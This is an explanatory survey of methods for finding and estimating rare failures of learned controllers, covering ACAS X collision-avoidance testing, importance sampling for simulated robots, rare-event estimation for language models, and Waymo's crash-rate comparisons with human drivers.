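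- for each step, the logarithm of the probability density of the chosen disturbance
- at the end of a run with a near collision, a fixed bonus
- at the end of any other run, minus the distance by which the aircraft missed each other

The miss distance guides the learner towards a collision before it has found one. Once it can reach a collision and collect the bonus, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely path to the same event, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, a path with two disturbances of probability 0.1 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.02, so it earns a higher reward than a path with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.005.

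The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state was inaccessible. The learner therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. Monte Carlo tree search directed more of the attempts towards promising sequences of seeds.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system gave its advice but before the pilot responded, so a pilot who then climbed was starting from below the other aircraft. Others involved fast turns, a sudden dive or climb towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who first did the opposite of what the system advised. Most of the near collisions had several causes. Ordinary random simulation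 found none in the same computing time.

In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. Some came from a weakness in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages so that one goes up and the other down. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they move around it. But sometimes all three received contradictory messages and were then all told to keep the same vertical speed. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it in 2018.

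The group also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X alerts later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. This follows from the costs ACAS X is optimised for, and a designer who wants to remove these cases has to accept more alerts elsewhere.

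### A likely path is not a failure probability

Lee and colleagues started from situations that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the learner then steered the aircraft towards one. The 18 successful searches out of 100 therefore do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time.

The score of the path it finds is not a failure probability either. One of the crossing encounters had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a density depends on the units of measurement. Measuring 40 random accelerations in metres instead of feet would multiply the path's density by more than 10²⁰ without changing the risk. Lee and colleagues describe the figure as an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

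Even where each path has an ordinary probability, the probability of failure is the sum over all paths that end in failure. Suppose that one kind of collision can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. A search for the most likely path returns the first kind, although the second is ten times as likely overall. To estimate the total, testers need a method such as importance sampling, which corrects for sampling dangerous runs more often than they occur. A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence that none exists, because the learner may have missed it.

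### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and its tables take up a lot of memory. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) describes a proposal to replace a 2-gigabyte table with 45 small neural networks that together occupy less than 3 megabytes. But a network only approximates the table, and nobody can check its answer to every possible input one by one.

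Formal verification tools address this by proving that a network's output has a given property for all inputs in a range. One property is that the network advises an upward manoeuvre whenever both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. The 2022 paper checked one property on 27 of the 45 networks, using smaller networks with a known error to speed up the work.

Most of these proofs cover a single decision, but each piece of advice changes the situation for the next one. A property that holds for every decision therefore does not guarantee a safe encounter. For example, a network could satisfy the rule "always advise a turn when another aircraft is close ahead" by alternating between left and right, and the aircraft following its advice could fly straight into the other one.

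Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters instead. They found that the early networks could fail to prevent a collision even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. This result applies to the prototype, not to the table-based system that regulators approved.

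More recent work aims to keep the table's decisions exactly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) discusses Safety Nets, which divide the possible situations into boxes and check whether the network's advice agrees with the table in each one. They combine the network with the table to guarantee agreement everywhere. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) instead compress the table without a network, into a graph of yes-or-no tests that preserves every entry and can be searched for violations of a stated rule. With both methods, the compressed version provably gives the same advice as the original. Simulation is still needed to estimate how often that advice fails to prevent a collision.

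### Standards and deployment

RTCA, a US body that develops standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. RTCA's current standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A, and the Federal Aviation Administration's order TSO-C219 sets the requirements for manufacturers' equipment. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) names TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only collision avoidance systems mandated for operations in Europe. Both systems will be in use for many years, so ACAS Xa uses the same coordination messages as TCAS.

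The approval process for a network that learns its advice is unfinished. AS6983, a standard covering machine learning in aviation, was still forthcoming in August 2026.

ACAS X also has versions for large and small unmanned aircraft, and one for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is being developed. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, the world's first mid-air collision involving a passenger jet in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

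## A simulated humanoid and a simulated car: finding and counting rare failures

The search that found 18 near collisions in 100 aircraft encounters did not measure how often such encounters go wrong. Failure rates are also hard to measure for learned controllers, because a well-trained one may fail so rarely that ordinary tests miss every failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs and a simulated car that crashed about once in 1,000. They used records from the controllers' training to find failures quickly and then estimate the failure rate.

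### Why average return is a poor test

Suppose a successful run earns 1,000 points on average and a failed run earns nothing. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs averages 999 points, and one that fails once in 100,000 averages 999.99. The first fails a hundred times as often, but its average is only about 1 point lower. If successful runs have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 50/√100 = 5 points, so 100 runs are too few to detect the difference.

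A tester would need about 24,500 runs of each controller to make the difference twice its standard error. Counting failures can distinguish the controllers with far fewer runs. In 3,000 runs, the more dangerous controller has a 95% chance of failing at least once, while the safer one has a 3% chance.

In some tasks the return contains even less information. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise, a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a point per step, up to 500. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that every successful run has the same return, whether the pole hardly moved or nearly fell. Their controller failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests, yet its average return must have been above 498.8 out of 500.

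Average return usually rises fairly steadily during training, but reliability may not. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid's controller at regular intervals and found that the failure rate went up and down, and that the final version was not a reliable choice. They suggest that the learner encountered too few failures to learn much from them.

### What random tests can prove

Suppose a tester makes n independent runs and none of them fails. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

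(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that a system meets the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours, the tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

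*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for tests in which some runs fail. The upper bound is the largest failure probability p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures, or fewer, is at least 5%. The table applies this rule to rare failures.

| Failures in n runs | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
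|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 5/n | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 10/n | 17.0/n |

An accurate estimate of the failure rate takes many more runs than an upper bound. With k failures, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs, 100 failures would take about 11 million runs.

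The bound also requires that the runs come from the conditions of actual use and that the controller stay the same throughout. If the designers retrain it after a failure, the count starts again from zero. Choosing among several controllers weakens the evidence too. Suppose 20 controllers all have a failure probability of 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of completing n runs without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Reporting only that controller's result would make it look safer than it is.

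### The two controllers

The humanoid can move its joints in 21 ways and has to stay standing for up to 1,000 steps. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Each run starts from one of about 60 million poses, which Uesato and colleagues took from the runs of a separately trained controller. The car earns reward for its speed along a track and fails if it touches a wall. Twelve numbers define the shape of the track.

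Uesato and colleagues made both controllers more reliable than usual so that they could study rare failures. For example, training the car on sharper bends than those in the tests cut its failure rate about twentyfold.

By the rule above, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the just under 300,000 runs the humanoid trained for. Testers usually make far fewer runs, so most would conclude that this humanoid never falls.

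### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues trained a *failure predictor*, f(x), which estimates the probability that the controller fails when a run starts from x. The tester uses this estimate only to choose where to start runs, without changing how the controller behaves. The safety critics of 2020 estimated a similar probability but used it to block risky actions.

The finished humanoid falls too rarely to provide examples for training a predictor, but it fell much more often earlier in training, and those runs had already been recorded. Each record contains the starting pose, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the humanoid fell. Uesato and colleagues discarded the earliest runs, in which the controllers failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and 150,000 for the car. The predictor then learned to estimate the outcome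 of each run from the other three items in its record.

For the humanoid, the predictor finds the 32 most similar examples in the records and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. If even the closest examples are very different, the estimate moves towards one half. The predictor therefore rates an unfamiliar pose as risky, and the tester is more likely to try it.

To search for a failure, the program draws 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid or 1,000 tracks for the car from the distribution used in ordinary tests. It runs the controller from the start with the highest predicted risk, then repeats with a new draw until the controller fails. The table gives medians over five controllers for each task.

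| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs to find a failure, random tests | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Expected time, random tests | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Expected time with the predictor, including its training | 76 minutes | 6 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which repeats every start that led to a failure in training, beginning with the most recent. This took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure of the humanoid. For one of the five humanoid controllers, none of the old failures happened again, so the tester had to go back to random tests. Fewer than 20 of the car's old failures were on tracks that could occur in the tests, and the car did not crash on any of those tracks when they were repeated. The method can miss failures because a controller can learn to handle the situations in which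 it once failed and still fail in others.

### From finding failures to counting them

*Importance sampling* turns the results of tests that favour dangerous starts into an estimate of the failure probability. Let u(x) be how often start x occurs in normal use and q(x) how often the tester chooses it. The estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ × u(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio u/q is the *weight* of the run. If the tester chooses an awkward pose 50 times as often as it occurs in use, each fall from it counts for one fiftieth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester has some chance of choosing every start from which the controller can fail.

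The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies. Uesato and colleagues show that the best choice is

q(x) proportional to u(x) × √f(x)

where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. The variance depends on q only through the sum of u(x)² f(x)/q(x), and this choice makes that sum as small as possible.

Suppose 1% of starting poses are awkward and cause a fall once in 100 runs, while the other 99% cause a fall once in a million. The overall failure probability is about 0.0001. The formula gives the awkward poses a share of 0.01 × √0.01 = 0.001 and the ordinary ones 0.99 × √0.000001 = 0.00099, so the tester should divide the runs almost equally between them. In 1,000 runs, about 500 start from awkward poses and 5 of those end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the overall probability. A random test of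 the same length has a 10% chance of including any fall, and random testing needs about 26 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

Choosing starts in proportion to u(x) × f(x), without the square root, would put 99% of the runs in this example on awkward poses. The estimate would vary just as much as with random testing, because a fall from an ordinary pose would be very rare but would have a weight of about 100. The square root matters because chance still affects the outcome after the start. If the start fully determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1 and the two rules would be the same.

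In practice the tester has only the learned predictor. The program draws a start from the normal distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x); otherwise it draws again. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise, but does not bias it as long as every prediction is above zero.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. The number fell from 11,000 with random testing to 750 for the car, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. Estimating the humanoid's failure probability still took hundreds of times as many runs as finding one fall, because the tests had to include every common way of falling.

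The method also helped the tester choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid's controller. After 500,000 random tests, 36 of them had never failed, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. With the predictor, the tester could choose a version more than three times as reliable.

### When weak and strong controllers fail differently

The method assumes that weak and strong controllers fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is a product:

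f(x, controller) = difficulty of start x × weakness of the controller

The weak versions provide many examples, so the predictor can then learn from them which starts are difficult. It may badly overestimate how often the finished controller fails, but this doesn't matter because doubling every prediction wouldn't change which starts the tester chooses.

The method becomes unreliable if the finished controller fails in a way the weaker versions did not. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one pose in 10,000 always makes the finished humanoid fall, although the weaker versions handled it well. This doubles the true failure probability to 0.0002. The predictor gives the pose an ordinary risk score, so 1,000 guided runs have only a 5% chance of including it. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value, and nothing in the results reveals the error. If the pose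 is included, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.0021, ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many such tests, but a tester usually runs only one.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their results suggest that it did not arise in these two tasks, since the guided estimates agreed with random tests of 5 million runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Few testers could run that many random tests. They propose running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

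Dietrich and colleagues mix the two kinds of test. They start from a set of initial states that should be safe according to a simplified model, and test it on a more realistic one. A share α of the tests comes from a region where earlier runs suggest that failures are concentrated, and the rest come from the whole set. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which makes a guaranteed bound possible. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

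p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where N is the number of tests and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car braking behind another. They computed the set of starting states that should be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then tested it with braking limited to 3. About 0.85% of starts led to a collision, almost all of them near the edge of the set. With guided tests, the bound on the collision rate approached this figure faster than with random tests. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the gain was small. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38% with guided tests and 1.43% with random ones, while the true value was about 1.37%.

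The bound is less useful for very rare failures. At 95% confidence with α = 0.15, its last term alone is about 10/N, even if no test fails, while N random tests without a failure give a bound of 3/N. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million with this bound would therefore take at least 10 million guided runs, compared with 3 million random runs if none fail. Guided tests can estimate a tiny probability from far fewer runs, but only if the tester trusts that the predictor hasn't missed anything important.

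Testers without useful records can instead rely on what they know about the task. Lin and colleagues first test the most difficult starting states, such as a pole already leaning and moving fast, then spread later tests as evenly as possible over the rest. They call this failure-based testing, although it does not repeat past failures. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz is an earlier method that uses the return to guide its search.

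| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random | Difficult cases first | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

The return was a poor guide in Cart Pole, where all successful runs score the same. It was an excellent guide in Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a flag before time runs out and loses a point for every step, so a low return suggests the car almost failed.

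The advantage for the humanoid is probably smaller than it looks. With 112 failures in 100,000 runs, random testing should need about 893 runs on average to find one, so the figure of 1,261 was partly bad luck. Compared with that average, starting with difficult cases saved about 40% of the tests rather than 58%. This kind of search also can't estimate the probability of failure, because its tests aren't weighted to reflect normal use.

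### Training on risky ground

A failure predictor can also help make a controller safer. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, worked with a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, crossing uneven ground. Its original controller failed in 0.0358% of runs, or about one in 2,800. Failures included falls, hard impacts, getting stuck and not finishing the course in time.

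At each step, the predictor scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows, and the simulator favours the risky ones. He and colleagues trained a second controller, the specialist, on the resulting runs, and repeated the process for six rounds. When the robot runs, a gate hands control to the specialist if the predicted risk is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the original controller in charge.

| Version | Failure rate | Change |
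|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.0358% | – |
| After 3 rounds, threshold 0.8 | 0.0248% | −31% |
| After 6 rounds, threshold 0.8 | 0.0243% | −32% |
| Same specialist, threshold 0.5 | 0.0147% | −59% |
| Trained on randomly chosen ground, best of 3 rounds | 0.0357% | 0% |

About 45% of the total reduction came from changing the threshold, with no further training. The researchers chose the new threshold on separate runs, so they did not tune it to the test. The comparison with randomly chosen ground is harder to interpret because the two versions also had different training settings. The comparison on a simulated robot arm is fairer because both versions used the same settings. After 12 rounds of training, the arm failed in 2.34% of runs when trained on risky cases and 3.36% when trained on random ones.

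Each failure rate for the Go2 is estimated from about 120,000 weighted runs. The same number of random runs would contain about 43 failures of the original controller and 18 of the final version, with standard errors of roughly 15% and 24%. The risky ground produced many more failures. In matched runs, the final version succeeded 681 times where the original had failed, and failed 335 times where the original had succeeded. But the weight of a run is the product of its weights at every step, so a few runs can dominate the estimate, and the number of failures alone doesn't show how precise it is. He and colleagues plot 95% intervals for the main results, but these don't include the variation from repeating the training, and the small changes between the third and sixth rounds could well be noise.

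The same predictor determines the training data, the gate's decisions and the choice of tests. If it underestimates the risk of some kind of ground, the specialist trains little on that ground, the gate leaves the original controller in charge there, and the tests seldom include it. A small share of the choices are uniformly random, so every kind of ground has some chance of appearing, but a separate random test would be better evidence that the predictor doesn't seriously underestimate any risk.

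### From the simulator to the machine

More simulated runs cannot correct an error in the simulator, so testers also need results from the real machine. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes two established ways to combine simulated and real tests.

One option is to run every test on the real machine and use the simulator only to choose the tests. Importance sampling then corrects the estimated failure rate for how the tests were chosen. He and colleagues did something similar with a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using a predictor trained on earlier real attempts. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% with the original controller (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% with the new system (1.3% to 6.6%), though both intervals were wide.

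Much of this uncertainty comes from the unequal weights. The *effective sample size* is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of trials when the weights are all equal and is smaller when they differ. For the arm it was 12.4, so the 50 trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

The other approach is to correct the simulator's error. The tester does some real trials, simulates the same situations and adds the average difference to the simulated failure rate:

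estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome)

Correcting a simulated estimate with matched real trials works well for a quantity that varies in every trial, such as how far a robot misses its target, but it adds little for rare failures. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 0.01%, and neither the robot nor the simulator fails in 100 matched trials. The correction is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.01%, a figure that comes entirely from the simulator. The 100 real trials without a failure only show that the real rate is below about 3%.

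Mahboob and colleagues propose a third method that doesn't need an accurate simulator. Before each real trial, several different simulators predict whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The program then places an imaginary bet, which is larger when the predicted difference is large and the uncertainty is small. The final estimate weights each real result by the size of its bet. This estimate is more accurate than a simple average if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

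They tested the method on a real arm that had to move a bucket 102 millimetres, using 119 trials as the reference. Over 30 trials, most of their collections of simulators estimated the average placement error better than a simple average did, but a deliberately lopsided collection did not. None of their experiments measured a rare failure, and the method would have the same difficulty with one. If all 30 trials succeed, every outcome is 0, so any weighted average of them is also 0.

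### Events as rare as one in a billion

Rare events also matter for language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. Random sampling would need about 100 billion answers to estimate a probability that small with a relative standard error of 10%.

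The humanoid's testers could choose only the starting pose. Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the model itself. They train a modified copy to produce the event more often, sample answers from the copy and weight each by

probability under the original model / probability under the copy

They can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities of each *token* (word or word fragment) in the answer, given the tokens before it. The copy has a similar role to the humanoid's weaker versions, but Yang and colleagues create it on purpose. A penalty during training keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.

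Most of the test events were the appearance of a particular token in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their true probabilities can be measured independently. At each position, the model assigns the token a probability even if it chooses another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an accurate reference value from far fewer answers than counting appearances would.

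The table shows the average number of answers needed to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million when 95% of estimates must be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Model and length of answer | Random sampling | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

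These figures exclude the 38,400 answers used to train each copy. With all computation included, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for GPT-2 Small.

The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens in any order. With training included, the method was about 11 times as efficient as random sampling for the rarest of the five events, which had a probability of about four in a million, but less efficient for the other four.

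The method needs a signal that guides the copy towards the event before the copy has ever produced it. When the event is a single token, the signal is that token's probability. An event such as an AI agent deleting an important database has no obvious signal. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step the event requires, such as issuing a delete command.

The copy can also learn one common route to the event and miss others. The weights in a sample may then look almost equal, and the effective sample size high, because the missed routes never appear. Yang and colleagues could detect such errors because they knew the true probabilities, which someone testing for an unknown risk does not.

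### What to report about a learned controller

Saying that a controller is "99.999% reliable" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The following example uses invented test results for a humanoid like the one from 2018.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | Head below 0.7 metres |
| Time horizon | 1,000 steps |
| Start distribution | Poses drawn at random from another controller's successful runs |
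| Number of runs | 330,000, all simulated |
| Failures | 3 |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 1 in 110,000; between 1 in 530,000 and 1 in 38,000 |

The report should also identify the exact controller and how it chooses actions. Uesato and colleagues roughly halved the car's failure rate only by having the controller always take its most likely action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. If the testers tried several controllers or retrained one after a failure, the report should say so.

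Readers of weighted test results need to know how the testers chose the starts, what share they drew at random, the effective sample size and the largest weight, as well as the number of runs and failures. Simulated and real runs belong in separate rows. If the humanoid had also completed 50 real runs without falling, the upper bound on its fall rate from those runs alone would be about 6%, more than 2,000 times the upper end of the simulated interval.

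## Road vehicles: measuring crashes per mile

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so researchers can measure some of their failure rates without a simulator. These rates are for the whole vehicle, whose software usually combines several methods. A common design has separate programs for recognising objects, predicting how they will move and planning a path. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, a 2026 survey, also covers software that imitates human drivers and software built on vision-language models.

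Driving software may use reinforcement learning only late in its training. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first learns from recorded drives and then improves through reinforcement learning. The paper reports 45.5% fewer collisions in an industrial simulator, and a road test of about 200 kilometres in which no human had to take over. By the 3/n rule, that test shows with 95% confidence only that takeovers happen less than once every 67 kilometres on average.

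### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance p of a death in any one mile was 0.0000000109. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3.0/p) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

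A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive the required distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks.

Testing for more frequent events takes far fewer miles. The table applies the same formula to the study's other rates for human drivers, listed in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

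| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, because the cars must drive further if even one event occurs during the test. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe enough.

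Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2026 that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and it compares these reports with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

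| Event | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts and cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash count, with the human rate taken as exact.

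Like the risk ratio in aviation, the comparison divides one rate by another. But the aircraft testers could replay the same encounters with and without the system. Waymo's cars and human drivers make different journeys at different times, so some of the difference in their crash rates could come from the journeys.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, counting only random variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

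### Which crashes to count

The crash rate per mile depends heavily on which events count as crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as having crashed. Of the 736 incidents reported by all companies on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Nobody keeps comparable records of minor scrapes by human drivers, so there is no fair human benchmark for a rate that counts any contact.

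Police crash records are also incomplete in some places. California's systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so Waymo (2025) removed police-reported crashes from its main comparison. The missing records may explain part of the gap between two results for San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo's later figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons also cover different periods and use different benchmarks.

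Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, while crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo car itself were 95% less frequent. The first measure includes harm to people in other cars, so it better reflects the effect on everyone on the road.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, when human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

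### What the mileage can settle

The differences between Waymo and human drivers in injuries and airbag deployments are too large to be explained by chance. Serious injuries are rarer, but Waymo had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and that gap is also far beyond chance. Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles, and Waymo had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of also having none.

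It is not yet clear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of their test. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison and does not report deaths separately. The human rate is also only a rough guide, because it is a national figure that includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

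A very safe fleet could probably show within a billion miles that its death rate is lower than the human rate. Suppose its true death rate is a fifth of the human rate. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 10.9 deaths and the fleet about 2.2. Five deaths or fewer would be enough to show the difference with 95% confidence, and the fleet would have a 98% chance of recording so few. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach a billion miles about three and a half years after June 2026.

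### Objections to the comparison

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage. For other companies, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports driverless crashes, and states that this comparison cannot measure rates. The mix can easily mislead, because a crash type can make up a larger share of crashes even when it happens less often. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in the human benchmark, although Waymo has about half as many per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for other crash types are even further below the benchmark.

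The crash rate also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous.

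NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction does not depend on the adjustment. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

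Driverless car companies could also leave crashes out of their reports. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and that NHTSA can investigate gaps. But Cruise, a former competitor, admitted submitting incomplete information after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that NHTSA fined Cruise about $1.5 million. General Motors, Cruise's owner, wound down the taxi programme in December 2024.

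A company also chooses where its cars operate, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet also has 2.8 crashes per million miles, its crash rate equals the city average but is 42% lower than that of human drivers on the same mix of streets.

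The adjustment cannot account for time of day because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. This matters because crashes are generally more frequent late at night. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and the results don't cover driving in it.

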